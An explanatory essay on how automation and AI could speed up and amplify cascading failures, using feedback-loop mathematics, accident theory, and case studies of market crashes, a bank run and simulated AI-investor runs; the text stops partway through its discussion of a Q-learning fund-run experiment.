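# How AI could speed up and amplify failures in markets, cyber systems and deterrence

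## What makes a failure fast and hard to contain?

In a cascading failure, trouble in one part of a system sets off trouble in others, and the total damage far exceeds what the first fault could have done alone. Stock market crashes, outbreaks of malicious software and crises between nuclear-armed states can all take this form. In each of these fields, artificial intelligence (AI) does, or could soon do, work that people or simpler programs used to do. It might make such failures worse, and it might also help contain them. Engineers, sociologists and economists developed most of the concepts needed to tell these effects apart long before modern AI.

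Suppose a payments company installs a faulty update at 2:00 p.m., and its fraud filter begins to reject one valid card payment in fifty. The tills in most shops run the same software, which immediately retries any payment that fails. The extra traffic slows the company's servers, which causes healthy payments to time out, and the tills retry those too. By 2:04 almost no card payment in the country goes through, and the engineer on duty doesn't open the first alert until 2:06. The problem could have stayed small if the tills had waited a minute before retrying, if the shops had used different software, or if an automatic rule had cut off the retries once they passed a set limit. Engineers and stock exchanges call this kind of automatic cutoff a circuit breaker.

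### Feedback loops and loop gain

The retries form a feedback loop, a process whose output pushes it further the same way. Falling share prices do the same when they force indebted investors to sell, because the sales lower prices again. The loop gain, g, is the size of each further round relative to the round before. If every 100 failed payments cause another 50 to fail, the gain is 0.5. A first shock of 1,000 failures then leads to 500 more, those lead to 250, and the sum settles at a finite figure:

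total effect = first shock × (1 + g + g² + g³ + ...) = first shock / (1 − g)

A gain of 0.5 therefore doubles the shock, and a gain of 0.8 multiplies it by five. The total rises steeply as the gain approaches 1, reaching ten times the original shock at 0.9 and twenty times at 0.95. At 1, each round is as large as the last and the sum has no limit. Above 1, the rounds grow until something outside the formula ends them, for example when no payments are left to fail.

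*Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red* (Roe, 2008) reviews this mathematics for climate research, where it applies in the same form. (Roe calls g the "feedback factor" and uses "gain" for the whole multiplier.) Roe points out that a self-reinforcing loop with g below 1 amplifies a shock but does not run away. He also explains that loop gains add, so two loops can amplify a shock much more together than their separate effects suggest. If one loop alone multiplies a shock by 1.5 and another doubles it, together they multiply it by six, because the combined loop gain is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6 and 1/(1 − 5/6) is 6. A new AI-driven loop could therefore look harmless when tested alone and still do a lot of damage alongside an existing loop.

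Estimating a loop gain from the records of a real system is much harder. Filimonov and Sornette (2012) tried it in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, using a heavily traded futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Their statistical model separates price changes triggered by outside news from those triggered by earlier price changes. They estimated that the gain rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to above 0.7 from 2007, which means that one piece of news went from producing about 1.4 price changes in total to more than 3.3. The model counts price changes but ignores their size, so even a correct estimate would not show how far prices could fall.

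The estimate is in dispute. *Critical reflexivity in financial markets* (2013), which covers 14 years of the same contract, puts the gain close to 1 throughout, while the shortest reaction time fell as high-frequency trading spread and time records became finer. Filimonov and Sornette themselves then identified five sources of mostly upward bias in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013). The price feed is another problem. In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Lee (2026) studied eight liquid US stocks, most of which trade with the smallest permitted gap between buying and selling price. About half of the recorded changes in their best quotes come from states that vanish within a millisecond, many of them by-products of merging quotes from more than a dozen exchanges. Uncleaned data show about three times as much triggering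 within one second as cleaned data.

These figures do not prove that computer trading has pushed markets to the edge of instability. The evidence on speed is stronger. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, analyzed more than a year of data from a US futures exchange and found that the exchange's computers often process consecutive transactions less than a microsecond apart.

### Tight coupling and the argument over "normal accidents"

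Whether people can interrupt a loop depends on the design of the system around it. In a tightly coupled system, the parts are so closely linked that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. His book *Normal Accidents* (1984) lists the signs of tight coupling: processing cannot be delayed, the steps must come in a fixed order, only one method achieves the goal, there is little slack in supplies or staffing, and buffers must be designed in advance because nobody can improvise them in time.

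Perrow combined tight coupling with a second property, interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. He argues that small failures always occur because no component is perfect, and that in a complex system some of them will combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, the combination spreads before the operators understand it, and their first actions may make it worse. Extra safeguards do not solve the problem, because they add parts and therefore new interactions. Perrow points to Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped to produce the meltdown. Such systems will therefore have accidents, however good the staff. Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, though he says they are uncommon, even rare.

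The slack in a loosely coupled system keeps a disturbance from spreading, but it also "muffles warnings", as Perrow put it in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling too early during a leak. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo urging a warning to other plants. The memo was still moving between departments when the operators at Three Mile Island did the same thing and made a serious accident worse.

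The best-known reply came from researchers who studied organisations that fail much less often than one would expect. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, spent time aboard US aircraft carriers, where a young crew launches and lands jets on a crowded deck even though it is almost completely replaced about every forty months. They credited constant retraining and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailor must halt flight operations on seeing a danger, with no penalty for being wrong. Sailors need this authority because events on the deck can happen too fast for an appeal up the chain of command.

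Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticized both theories. Perrow's theory places aircraft and nuclear weapons among the most accident-prone systems, yet airliners crash very rarely and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident. Perrow rated manufacturing as low-risk, but it includes refineries and chemical plants, many of which have poor accident records. He had also conceded that some of the ratings might rest on a rough idea of the accident record, which would make the argument circular.

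Research on high-reliability organisations has weaknesses too. Air traffic control, a favourite example, is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors with limited handovers and keeping enough distance between aircraft for a controller to correct a mistake. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate, and that the researchers watched them in peacetime, when a captain could postpone a flight. A later retrospective in *Organizing for Reliability* concedes that the units studied did not necessarily represent their larger organisations.

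The engineers have the stronger argument. Tight coupling is largely a choice, usually made because slack costs money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) applies Perrow's theory to AI and gives the example of a "highly optimized" supply chain in which a minor disruption leads to rapid collapse. The people who optimised that chain could have kept more stock in the warehouse. Some constraints are outside planners' control, however, such as the flight time of an enemy missile.

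### The race between spread and response

Loop gain doesn't measure how long each round takes, but that can determine how large a failure becomes. If the gain is 0.8 and each round lasts an hour, staff who stop the process after two further rounds limit the total to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 times the first shock. If the gain is the same but each round lasts a second, the total reaches almost five times the first shock, about twice as much, before staff can intervene.

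A simpler formula applies to a failure that is still growing. If the harm doubles every d minutes, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over the response time T, which is the number of minutes from the start of the failure until someone or something stops it spreading.

| Doubling time d | Response time T | Growth before containment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 60 minutes | 64 times |
| 5 minutes | 60 minutes | 4,096 times |
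| 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 64 times |

Halving the doubling time of a failure squares its growth factor. Halving the response time as well restores the original factor, because growth depends only on the ratio of response time to doubling time. AI that speeds up the response can therefore cancel the effect of AI that speeds up the failure, and a study that measures only one of the two cannot show whether the world has become more dangerous.

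Response times are hard to halve in practice because a response is a series of steps. Suppose the 60 minutes consist of 10 to notice the problem, 20 to diagnose it, 20 to get approval for a shutdown and 10 to carry it out. An AI tool that cuts the first two steps from 30 minutes to 6 brings the total down to 36. If the harm doubles every 5 minutes, it still grows about 147-fold in that time. The slowest remaining step is then approval, which the carrier crews had removed.

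The formula also holds only up to a maximum amount of damage. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, eventually runs out of machines to infect, and beyond that point a faster worm does the same damage sooner. A shorter response time is not always better either, because a false nuclear alarm is most dangerous to a side that reacts at once.

### Fixed rules, learning systems and AI agents

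"AI" in this debate can mean several different things. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that a person wrote, as the tills do in the invented example. Most algorithmic trading (trading by computer program) runs on fixed rules or narrow statistical models. A learning system, such as a fraud filter trained on past payments, takes its behaviour from data. Its makers may not know how it will behave in conditions outside the range of those data. A large language model (LLM) is a learning system that is trained on large amounts of text and reads and writes language. It can also serve as an AI agent, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

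*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) distinguishes agents from other models by their ability to act rather than only produce predictions. That distinction is too simple on its own, since fixed-rule trading programs also act, and far faster than an LLM can write a sentence. The larger change is that LLM agents can do a wider range of tasks, including steps that used to need a person's judgement. The time that person took to think was often the only delay in the system.

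The 2010 flash crash, the famous computer worms and the false nuclear alarms of the Cold War all came before LLM agents. They are good evidence of how rapid failures work, but only indirect evidence of what newer AI adds.

AI may make behaviour more correlated, meaning that many actors make the same choice or the same error at the same time. One cause is a monoculture, in which many users depend on the same few models, programs or suppliers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on overlapping data and similar models may converge on the same strategy even though their owners never agreed on one. The same paper describes correlated human behaviour as always intentional, which is hard to reconcile with an ordinary bank run, where people herd without meaning to. AI could make herding more common or more exact.

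Adding more agents reduces the error of their average only up to a point if their errors are correlated. If 100 agents make independent errors, the typical error of their average is a tenth of a single agent's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, it is about half, and it stays there even with a million agents. (For N agents with correlation ρ, the factor is the square root of ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.) *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* derives a similar floor for the losses of a fleet of agents built on one model, and *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that shared errors can compound when the agents keep acting on a market that their own trades have moved. Correlated behaviour can therefore both enlarge the first shock and raise the loop gain.

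*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes three dangers that insurers need to treat separately: a single point of failure, correlated losses from a common trigger, and systemic risk from interactions between agents. The payments example contains all three. The company's servers were a single point of failure, the identical tills failed together, and the interaction between tills and servers created the loop of retries and slow servers. A second payments company would have reduced the dependence on those servers, but it might not have stopped the tills from failing together.

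Agents can also pass errors to each other directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes teams in which one agent accepts another's faulty output as valid and builds on it. Agents that share a model are less able to catch the mistake, according to the paper, because they also share the model's blind spots. It adds that more reliable agents pass on fewer errors. Better models could therefore reduce how much errors grow as they pass between agents, even while wide use of one model increases it.

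### Three claims to test

Warnings about AI often combine several claims. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, feared cascading failures as agents "exploit vulnerabilities faster than humans can intervene". This warning includes claims about both speed and control, and evidence for one does not establish the other.

The claim that AI makes failures faster means that AI shortens each round, or the doubling time. Researchers can test this by timing similar failures with and without AI. A faster failure may still end at the same size, as it does when the gain stays below 1 and nobody would have intervened anyway.

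The claim that AI makes failures larger needs evidence of a bigger initial shock, stronger feedback or more victims. Greater speed is not enough unless it also removes a chance to intervene that people would have used.

The claim that AI makes failures harder to stop depends on the ratio of response time to the failure's doubling time, and on whether the usual ways of stopping it still work at all. It is the hardest of the three claims to test fairly, because the people trying to contain the failure will have AI too. An experiment that gives AI only to the attacker or the panicking trader misses how it could help contain the failure.

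## What have fast market crashes already shown?

The best records of fast failures come from financial markets, because exchanges log every trade and regulators can later match trades to accounts. The crashes of the past four decades therefore provide a first test of whether automation makes failures faster, larger or harder to stop, though nearly all the programs involved followed fixed rules.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

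On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell by 22.6%. Many large investors were using portfolio insurance, a rule for limiting losses by selling as prices fall. They mostly sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index, because that was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares.

A simplified example shows how much a fund may have to sell under such a rule. Suppose a fund owns $80 million in shares and $20 million in cash, and its managers never want it to be worth less than $80 million. Its rule is to hold shares worth four times its cushion, the amount by which its value exceeds that floor. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund is worth $92 million and its cushion shrinks from $20 million to $12 million. It can now hold only $48 million in shares, so it must sell a third of the $72 million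 it still has. If selling by all the funds that follow this rule pushes prices down by another 5%, half the first fall, the loop gain is 0.5.

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls this kind of explanation the "Cascade Theory" and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash. In this account, a moderate fall in share prices led the insured funds to sell futures, which then became cheaper than the shares. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from such gaps, bought the futures and sold the shares. That lowered share prices further, and the insured funds sold more futures.

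Portfolio insurance was probably not the only cause. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* reports that it sped up the fall, but also that foreign investors had helped drive prices up beforehand. Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors*, treats it as one fashion among several. Share prices in Tokyo fell by more than 13% the next day, so fear was also spreading beyond the American funds that used portfolio insurance.

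The selling continued until the market closed. Before it reopened on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, promised to keep the financial system supplied with cash, and its New York branch phoned large banks to encourage them to lend. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes market functioning as severely impaired. But no recession and no significant bank runs followed, according to *The Federal Reserve’s Response to the 1987 Market Crash*. The Dow took about two years to regain its August 1987 peak.

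### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 computers handled most of the steps that had taken a day in 1987. On the afternoon of 6 May, US share indices were already down more than 4% amid worries about Greek government debt. They then fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published the official account that autumn, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

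| Eastern time, p.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts an automated sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and then rise |
| about 2:51 | The automated sale ends |
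| about 3:00 | Most shares are back at normal prices |

The company's program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

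High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold anything for long, were probably among the first buyers. They soon began to sell, and when few other buyers appeared, they passed the same contracts back and forth among themselves. In the last 15 seconds before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company's program counted all this trading as volume, so it sold faster.

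The program could not have kept this loop going by itself. If nobody resells the contracts, every 100 it sells add only 9 to its sales in the next minute, a loop gain of 0.09. If each contract changes hands k more times within the minute, the gain is 0.09 × (1 + k), which reaches 1 when k is about 10. A rule that is harmless in a calm market can therefore sustain its own selling when other programs trade rapidly with one another.

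The value of waiting orders to buy the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion before the big sale began, and to about $58 million just before the pause. During the pause, the exchange accepted new orders but carried out no trades, and buyers began to return.

The large seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, and it sold the other 40,000 in roughly six minutes afterwards, while prices were rising. The market recovered even though the program was selling more than twice as fast, so the problem before the pause had been a shortage of buyers.

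A second crisis hit individual shares just as the E-mini began to recover. Many trading firms' systems had paused automatically after extreme price moves, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. They did not know whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would later cancel trades, or whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Many firms withdrew from the market. Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", which are placeholder prices far from the normal price. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell, post them to meet a formal duty to quote. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and were back at $39.51 a minute later.

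Pausing was a sensible way for each firm to protect itself, but so many firms paused together that the market was left without buyers. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 p.m. level. Investors who had sold at half price did not have their trades cancelled, but more than 98% of the shares traded that afternoon changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

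### The dispute over what caused it

According to the official account, the fund company's sale triggered the crash, but many commentators blamed high-frequency trading. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined the role of high-frequency traders using CFTC records of more than 15,000 accounts. They classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders based on their behaviour in the three days before the crash. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. As prices fell, the link between price changes and their trading stayed much the same as on the previous days, whereas it changed for slower market makers.

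This counts against the idea that high-frequency traders started the crash. However, Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, as prices fell further. The researchers draw no causal conclusion from the timing. It is still plausible that the traders made the fall worse without changing their behaviour, since the same quick sale moves the price more when few buyers are left.

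Another explanation is that cross-market arbitrage broke down, as Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) argue in a different paper called *The Flash Crash*. Normally, if the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, traders buy the E-mini and sell SPY until the gap closes. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices in different trading venues had drifted apart before the crash, and that the shares affected first were the first to crash. At the worst point, sellers were offering the E-mini for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that the breakdown cost the large seller an extra $98.6 million to $229.8 million. They call their evidence for the mechanism "suggestive".

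In the official account, the same kind of arbitrage carried the fall from futures to shares. The two explanations are compatible, because a link between markets spreads shocks but also gives sellers access to more buyers. Cutting the link can therefore protect one market and hurt the other.

In 2015, US authorities charged a new suspect in the 2010 flash crash, the London-based trader Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Identifying him had taken them years (Fortune, 2016). He pleaded guilty in 2016. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's orders made up 20 to 29% of all waiting E-mini sell orders on the day of the crash, and he admitted contributing to the imbalance between sellers and buyers. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year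 of home detention, after what the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported as "extraordinary cooperation" with the government.

The case that Sarao caused the crash is weak. By the CFTC's account, his spoof orders were gone by 2:40 p.m. Eastern time, about a minute before the steep fall began, and he spoofed on many other days without a crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) rebuilt the list of waiting orders millisecond by millisecond. They found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no effect on later prices, and judged it "highly unlikely" that he had caused the crash. They could not rule out that other programs had reacted to his orders.

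Aldrich and colleagues also questioned whether the five-second pause had caused the recovery. Reports of SPY trades reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay passed 90 seconds, the reports were labelled late, and the recovery began at about that time. Traders may have come back because they could again tell which prices were current. Aldrich and colleagues describe this explanation as preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

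The most convincing explanation for the flash crash combines a nervous market, a very large sell order executed regardless of price, and intermediaries that could hold only a little of what was being sold. Probably none of these would have been enough alone. In the previous twelve months, there had been two single-day sales of E-mini futures at least as large, and neither was accompanied by a flash crash.

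### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that had once switched it on. The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares for a customer. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares to another part of the program and never tested the old function again, so it kept sending orders.

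When the market opened, the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, leaving Knight with about $3.5 billion in unwanted holdings of some stocks and $3.15 billion in unwanted bets against others. Perrow described this kind of failure, in which small faults combine in ways no one foresaw.

Knight's staff had chances to stop it. The company's computers had sent them 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions when trading began, but the monitoring tool could not block orders. While trying to fix the problem, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This switched on the old function there too.

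This failure did not require a feedback loop through prices. The server kept sending orders for as long as it stayed connected, and the final loss averaged about $10 million for every minute until Knight stopped them. An automatic limit on the company's total position could have kept the loss small. The wider market soon recovered, but Knight did not remain an independent firm. Its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading company, the following year.

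### The US Treasury market on 15 October 2014

The market for US government debt is among the largest and most liquid in the world, so investors can normally trade large amounts without moving the price much. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the 10-year Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points in six minutes, then rose almost all the way back in the next six. Yields fall when prices rise, so prices surged and then dropped.

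Disappointing retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but past experience suggested they should have moved the yield by only about 2 basis points. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, identifies no single cause for the swing and no trigger for its reversal.

The agencies' staff did find that the quantity of waiting orders had fallen to about a fifth of its usual level, while trading volume rose to six to ten times normal. Banks that deal in Treasuries widened the gap between their buying and selling prices, and for a time some offered almost nothing for sale. Principal trading firms, which trade their own money and mostly use fast programs, kept that gap narrow but offered smaller amounts. Some of their programs kept supplying the market while others bought aggressively as prices rose, mostly adding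 to positions they already held.

Trading never stopped, and the trading platforms cancelled no trades. By the evening the yield was only 6 basis points below the previous day's close. Automated trading had produced a violent swing that did little visible lasting damage, but investigators who had confidential trading records could not explain why it began or ended.

### Forced sales of crypto assets on 10 October 2025

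Leverage, or trading with borrowed money, increased traders' losses in the crypto crash of October 2025. Many crypto exchanges let a customer take a $10 position with a stake of $1. A 10% fall in price eliminates that stake, so the exchange's program closes the position shortly before the price falls that far. The sale lowers the price and brings other customers closer to having their positions closed, much as falling prices forced the insured funds to sell in 1987.

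President Trump's announcement of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods triggered the crash. CoinGlass, a company that collects data from the exchanges, counted more than $19 billion in forced liquidations within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. The worst of it lasted less than an hour. The exchanges had no common rule for halting trading, and the pressure eased as they ran out of vulnerable positions to close. Some exchanges also closed part of their customers' winning positions, because the losing traders' stakes no longer covered what they owed.

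Bitcoin recovered part of its loss within hours, but most traders whose positions the exchanges had closed did not benefit, because these forced sales took place at low prices.

### Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023

The run on Silicon Valley Bank took about two days, and no trading program drove it. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and planned to raise new capital. Many of its customers were technology start-ups that shared the same investors. Those investors advised the start-ups by phone and message to withdraw their money, which they could do online within minutes.

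Customers withdrew more than $40 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its failure. In 2008, customers of Washington Mutual, the largest US bank to fail, took about 16 days to withdraw $19 billion. About 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the limit for deposit insurance, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money before others did. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March and guaranteed all deposits two days later, which ended the uncertainty for its customers.

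Information and payments already moved almost instantly in this run, so its speed depended in large part on how quickly customers decided to withdraw their money. Unlike the swings of 2010 and 2014, the run also stemmed from real losses on the bank's bonds, and a five-second pause would not have restored the bonds' value.

### What carries over to AI

Automation made some market failures faster, but the fastest crashes did not do the most damage. Prices recovered within minutes in 2010 and 2014, while the slower fall of 1987 took years to reverse and that of 2023 destroyed a bank. These four cases are too few, and the original shocks too different, to establish a rule, but they are a good reason not to treat the speed of a crash as a measure of its harm.

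AI agents might not repeat the mistakes of these programs. The program that sold the 75,000 contracts ignored the price. An agent that noticed buyers were vanishing might have slowed its selling, and one assigned to read Knight's 97 e-mails might have raised the alarm before the market opened. The withdrawal of trading firms in 2010 is more worrying, because it was partly a human decision made under uncertainty. AI agents could make that decision in seconds. They might return to the market sooner than people did, or all leave it at once.

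No official inquiry appears to have attributed a market crash in 2025 or 2026 to AI agents, but that is only weak evidence that they have played no part. The records used in studies of the 2010 crash identify accounts and orders, and an order looks the same whether a fixed rule or a language model produced it. Investigators would need to know what software each firm was running. Aldrich and colleagues could not find this out even for the much simpler programs of 2010.

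A fast crash becomes a lasting crisis only if the low prices do damage that a rebound cannot undo. Leverage can cause such damage, as it did in October 2025, by forcing people to sell near the bottom. If the forced sellers are banks or large brokers, their losses can also make them insolvent and spread to their lenders. Knight's loss could have spread this way if the firm had been larger or more central to the financial system.

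Payments can fail even between solvent firms. The day after the 1987 crash, two large brokers waited hours for about $1.5 billion from a futures clearing house, which collects money from traders who have lost and pays those who have gained. A delay of several days could have forced solvent firms to default on their own payments, even if share prices had fully recovered by then.

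## Would AI investors run for the exit sooner than people do?

A bank or fund that could repay all its investors given time may still fail if too many want their money today. It then has to sell assets quickly at a discount, and the investors who stay bear the loss. Each investor therefore does better to stay if the others stay, but to try to leave first if they expect a rush. Economists call this a coordination problem. It can end in a run that leaves nearly everyone worse off, even though no investor made a mistake.

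AI investors might run sooner than people by acting faster on the same bad news, or by leaving over milder news that people would have ignored. Computers are faster than people, so researchers have mostly studied how bad the news has to be before AI investors leave. The answer so far depends on the kind of AI. Simple programs that learn by trial and error can start runs on healthy funds. LLMs did not do so when they made a single decision, but in a longer game they caused most of the simulated banks to fail.

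### How faster exits could make crises more likely

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) use a game-theoretic model to connect speed to the likelihood of a crisis. A crisis occurs when the share of investors who get out exceeds the financial system's resilience. A resilience of 0.4 means that the system can survive the exit of up to 40% of investors. Staying costs an investor c and pays b if there is no crisis. A share m of the investors are AI systems, which always get out if they try. People are slower and succeed with probability p.

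Nobody knows the resilience exactly. Each investor has a private estimate and leaves if it falls below some cutoff. An investor whose estimate lies right at the cutoff cannot tell whether most other estimates are higher or lower, so any share of would-be leavers, from none to all, seems equally likely. If everyone tried to leave, a share (1 − m)p + m would succeed. The chance that the system survives is therefore its resilience divided by that share, and staying is worthwhile only if this chance is at least c/b. A crisis follows whenever resilience is below

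crisis threshold = (c/b) × [(1 − m)p + m]

If c is half of b, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Chance p that a person gets out | No AI investors | Half AI | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.475 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the top row, a system with a resilience of 0.45 survives when half the investors are AI but fails when all of them are. If every level of resilience were equally likely, the chance of a crisis would rise from 30% with no AI investors to 50% with only AI investors. People's slowness protects the system in this model because some of those who try to leave fail to do so. An investor who knows this has less reason to fear that others will leave.

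The effect of adding AI depends on p, and the bottom row shows that it is zero if people can always get out in time. Where customers can withdraw online, as at Silicon Valley Bank, p may already be high without AI investors. The speed argument applies best where withdrawals still involve paperwork or a person who hesitates.

The model also doesn't include the passage of time. Each investor decides once, and speed is represented only as the certainty of getting out. This leaves out a possible calming effect, since an investor who is sure of a quick exit can wait for better information, though that assurance weakens if everyone else is just as quick. Danielsson and Uthemann, who want the authorities to develop their own AI systems, conclude that AI makes crises faster and more severe. The formula supports the narrower claim that a system with slow human investors becomes easier to topple as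 AI replaces them.

In the model, more precise private estimates don't change the threshold at which AI investors run, but they make the switch from staying to leaving sharper. Suppose the errors are spread evenly and can be as large as 0.05 in either direction. The share of investors who try to leave then goes from none to all as resilience falls by 0.10. If the errors can be no larger than 0.01, a fall of 0.02 is enough. A central bank that watches withdrawals for early signs of trouble would then see almost nothing until the run was under way.

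Common information is more dangerous than precise information. When all investors see the same figures and know that the others see them too, the model can have several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In one, everyone stays, and in another, everyone runs. The figures alone do not determine which occurs. AI also widens the range of resilience over which a run can happen. With p at 0.6, people acting alone cannot bring down a system whose resilience is above 0.6, because too few of them would get out. AI investors could bring down any system with resilience below 1.

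### Trial-and-error learners and the hot stove

The model assumes that AI investors reason as people do, only faster. In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues dropped that assumption and had AI systems take part in a simulated run on a mutual fund.

The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can redeem their shares early, which means handing them back for cash. Redeeming pays 1, but the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to raise that money. Those who stay share what is left, after the fund has earned a return that depends on its strength, a number between 0 and 1. If W other investors redeem, staying pays

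2 × strength × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

At a strength of 0.6, staying pays 1.20 if nobody else redeems and only about 0.79 if all 29 others do. The break-even point is 20 redemptions. Redeeming is better below a strength of 0.5, and staying is better above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between these bounds, "all stay" and "all redeem" are both equilibria. If each investor sees a slightly different private signal of the fund's strength, theory predicts a single point at which they switch between redeeming and staying, about 0.57 with these numbers.

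Some of the investors in the experiment used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program keeps a score for each action in each situation. It usually picks the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random to gather experience. After each round, the new score is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. Each program practised for 500,000 rounds, spread over 25 levels of fund strength.

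When the fund's return was certain, the Q-learning investors redeemed no sooner than theory predicts. They all switched from redeeming to staying at a strength of 0.558, which is where an investor would switch if it assumed that each of the others flipped a coin to decide.

The Q-learning investors behaved differently when a risk of default was added. A fund with a strength of 0.8 now paid 2 with a probability of 80% and nothing otherwise. The average return was unchanged, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. The Q-learning investors instead kept redeeming up to a strength of about 0.85, well inside the range where staying is better even if everyone else leaves.

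Anand and colleagues explain this by the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will avoid cold ones too. Suppose a program has learned the correct score of 1.6 for staying in a fund with a strength of 0.8 when nobody redeems. Five defaults in a row reduce that score to 0.94, just below the certain payoff of 1. The program now redeems, so it gets new information about the payoff from staying only in its random trials. These become rarer during training and make up fewer than one decision in a hundred by the end. A streak of five defaults is unlikely in any short run of rounds, but one is likely to occur somewhere in half a million. Each program that starts to redeem also lowers the payoff for those that still stay.

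Several variations support this explanation. When a default returned 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the switching point fell by about 0.20 and the programs no longer pulled out of strong funds. Slower learning delayed the drift towards redeeming, and the slowest learners hardly redeemed at all within the 500,000 rounds. The switching point rose to about 0.95 in a harsher version where all 50 investors could redeem and the fund could run out of cash.

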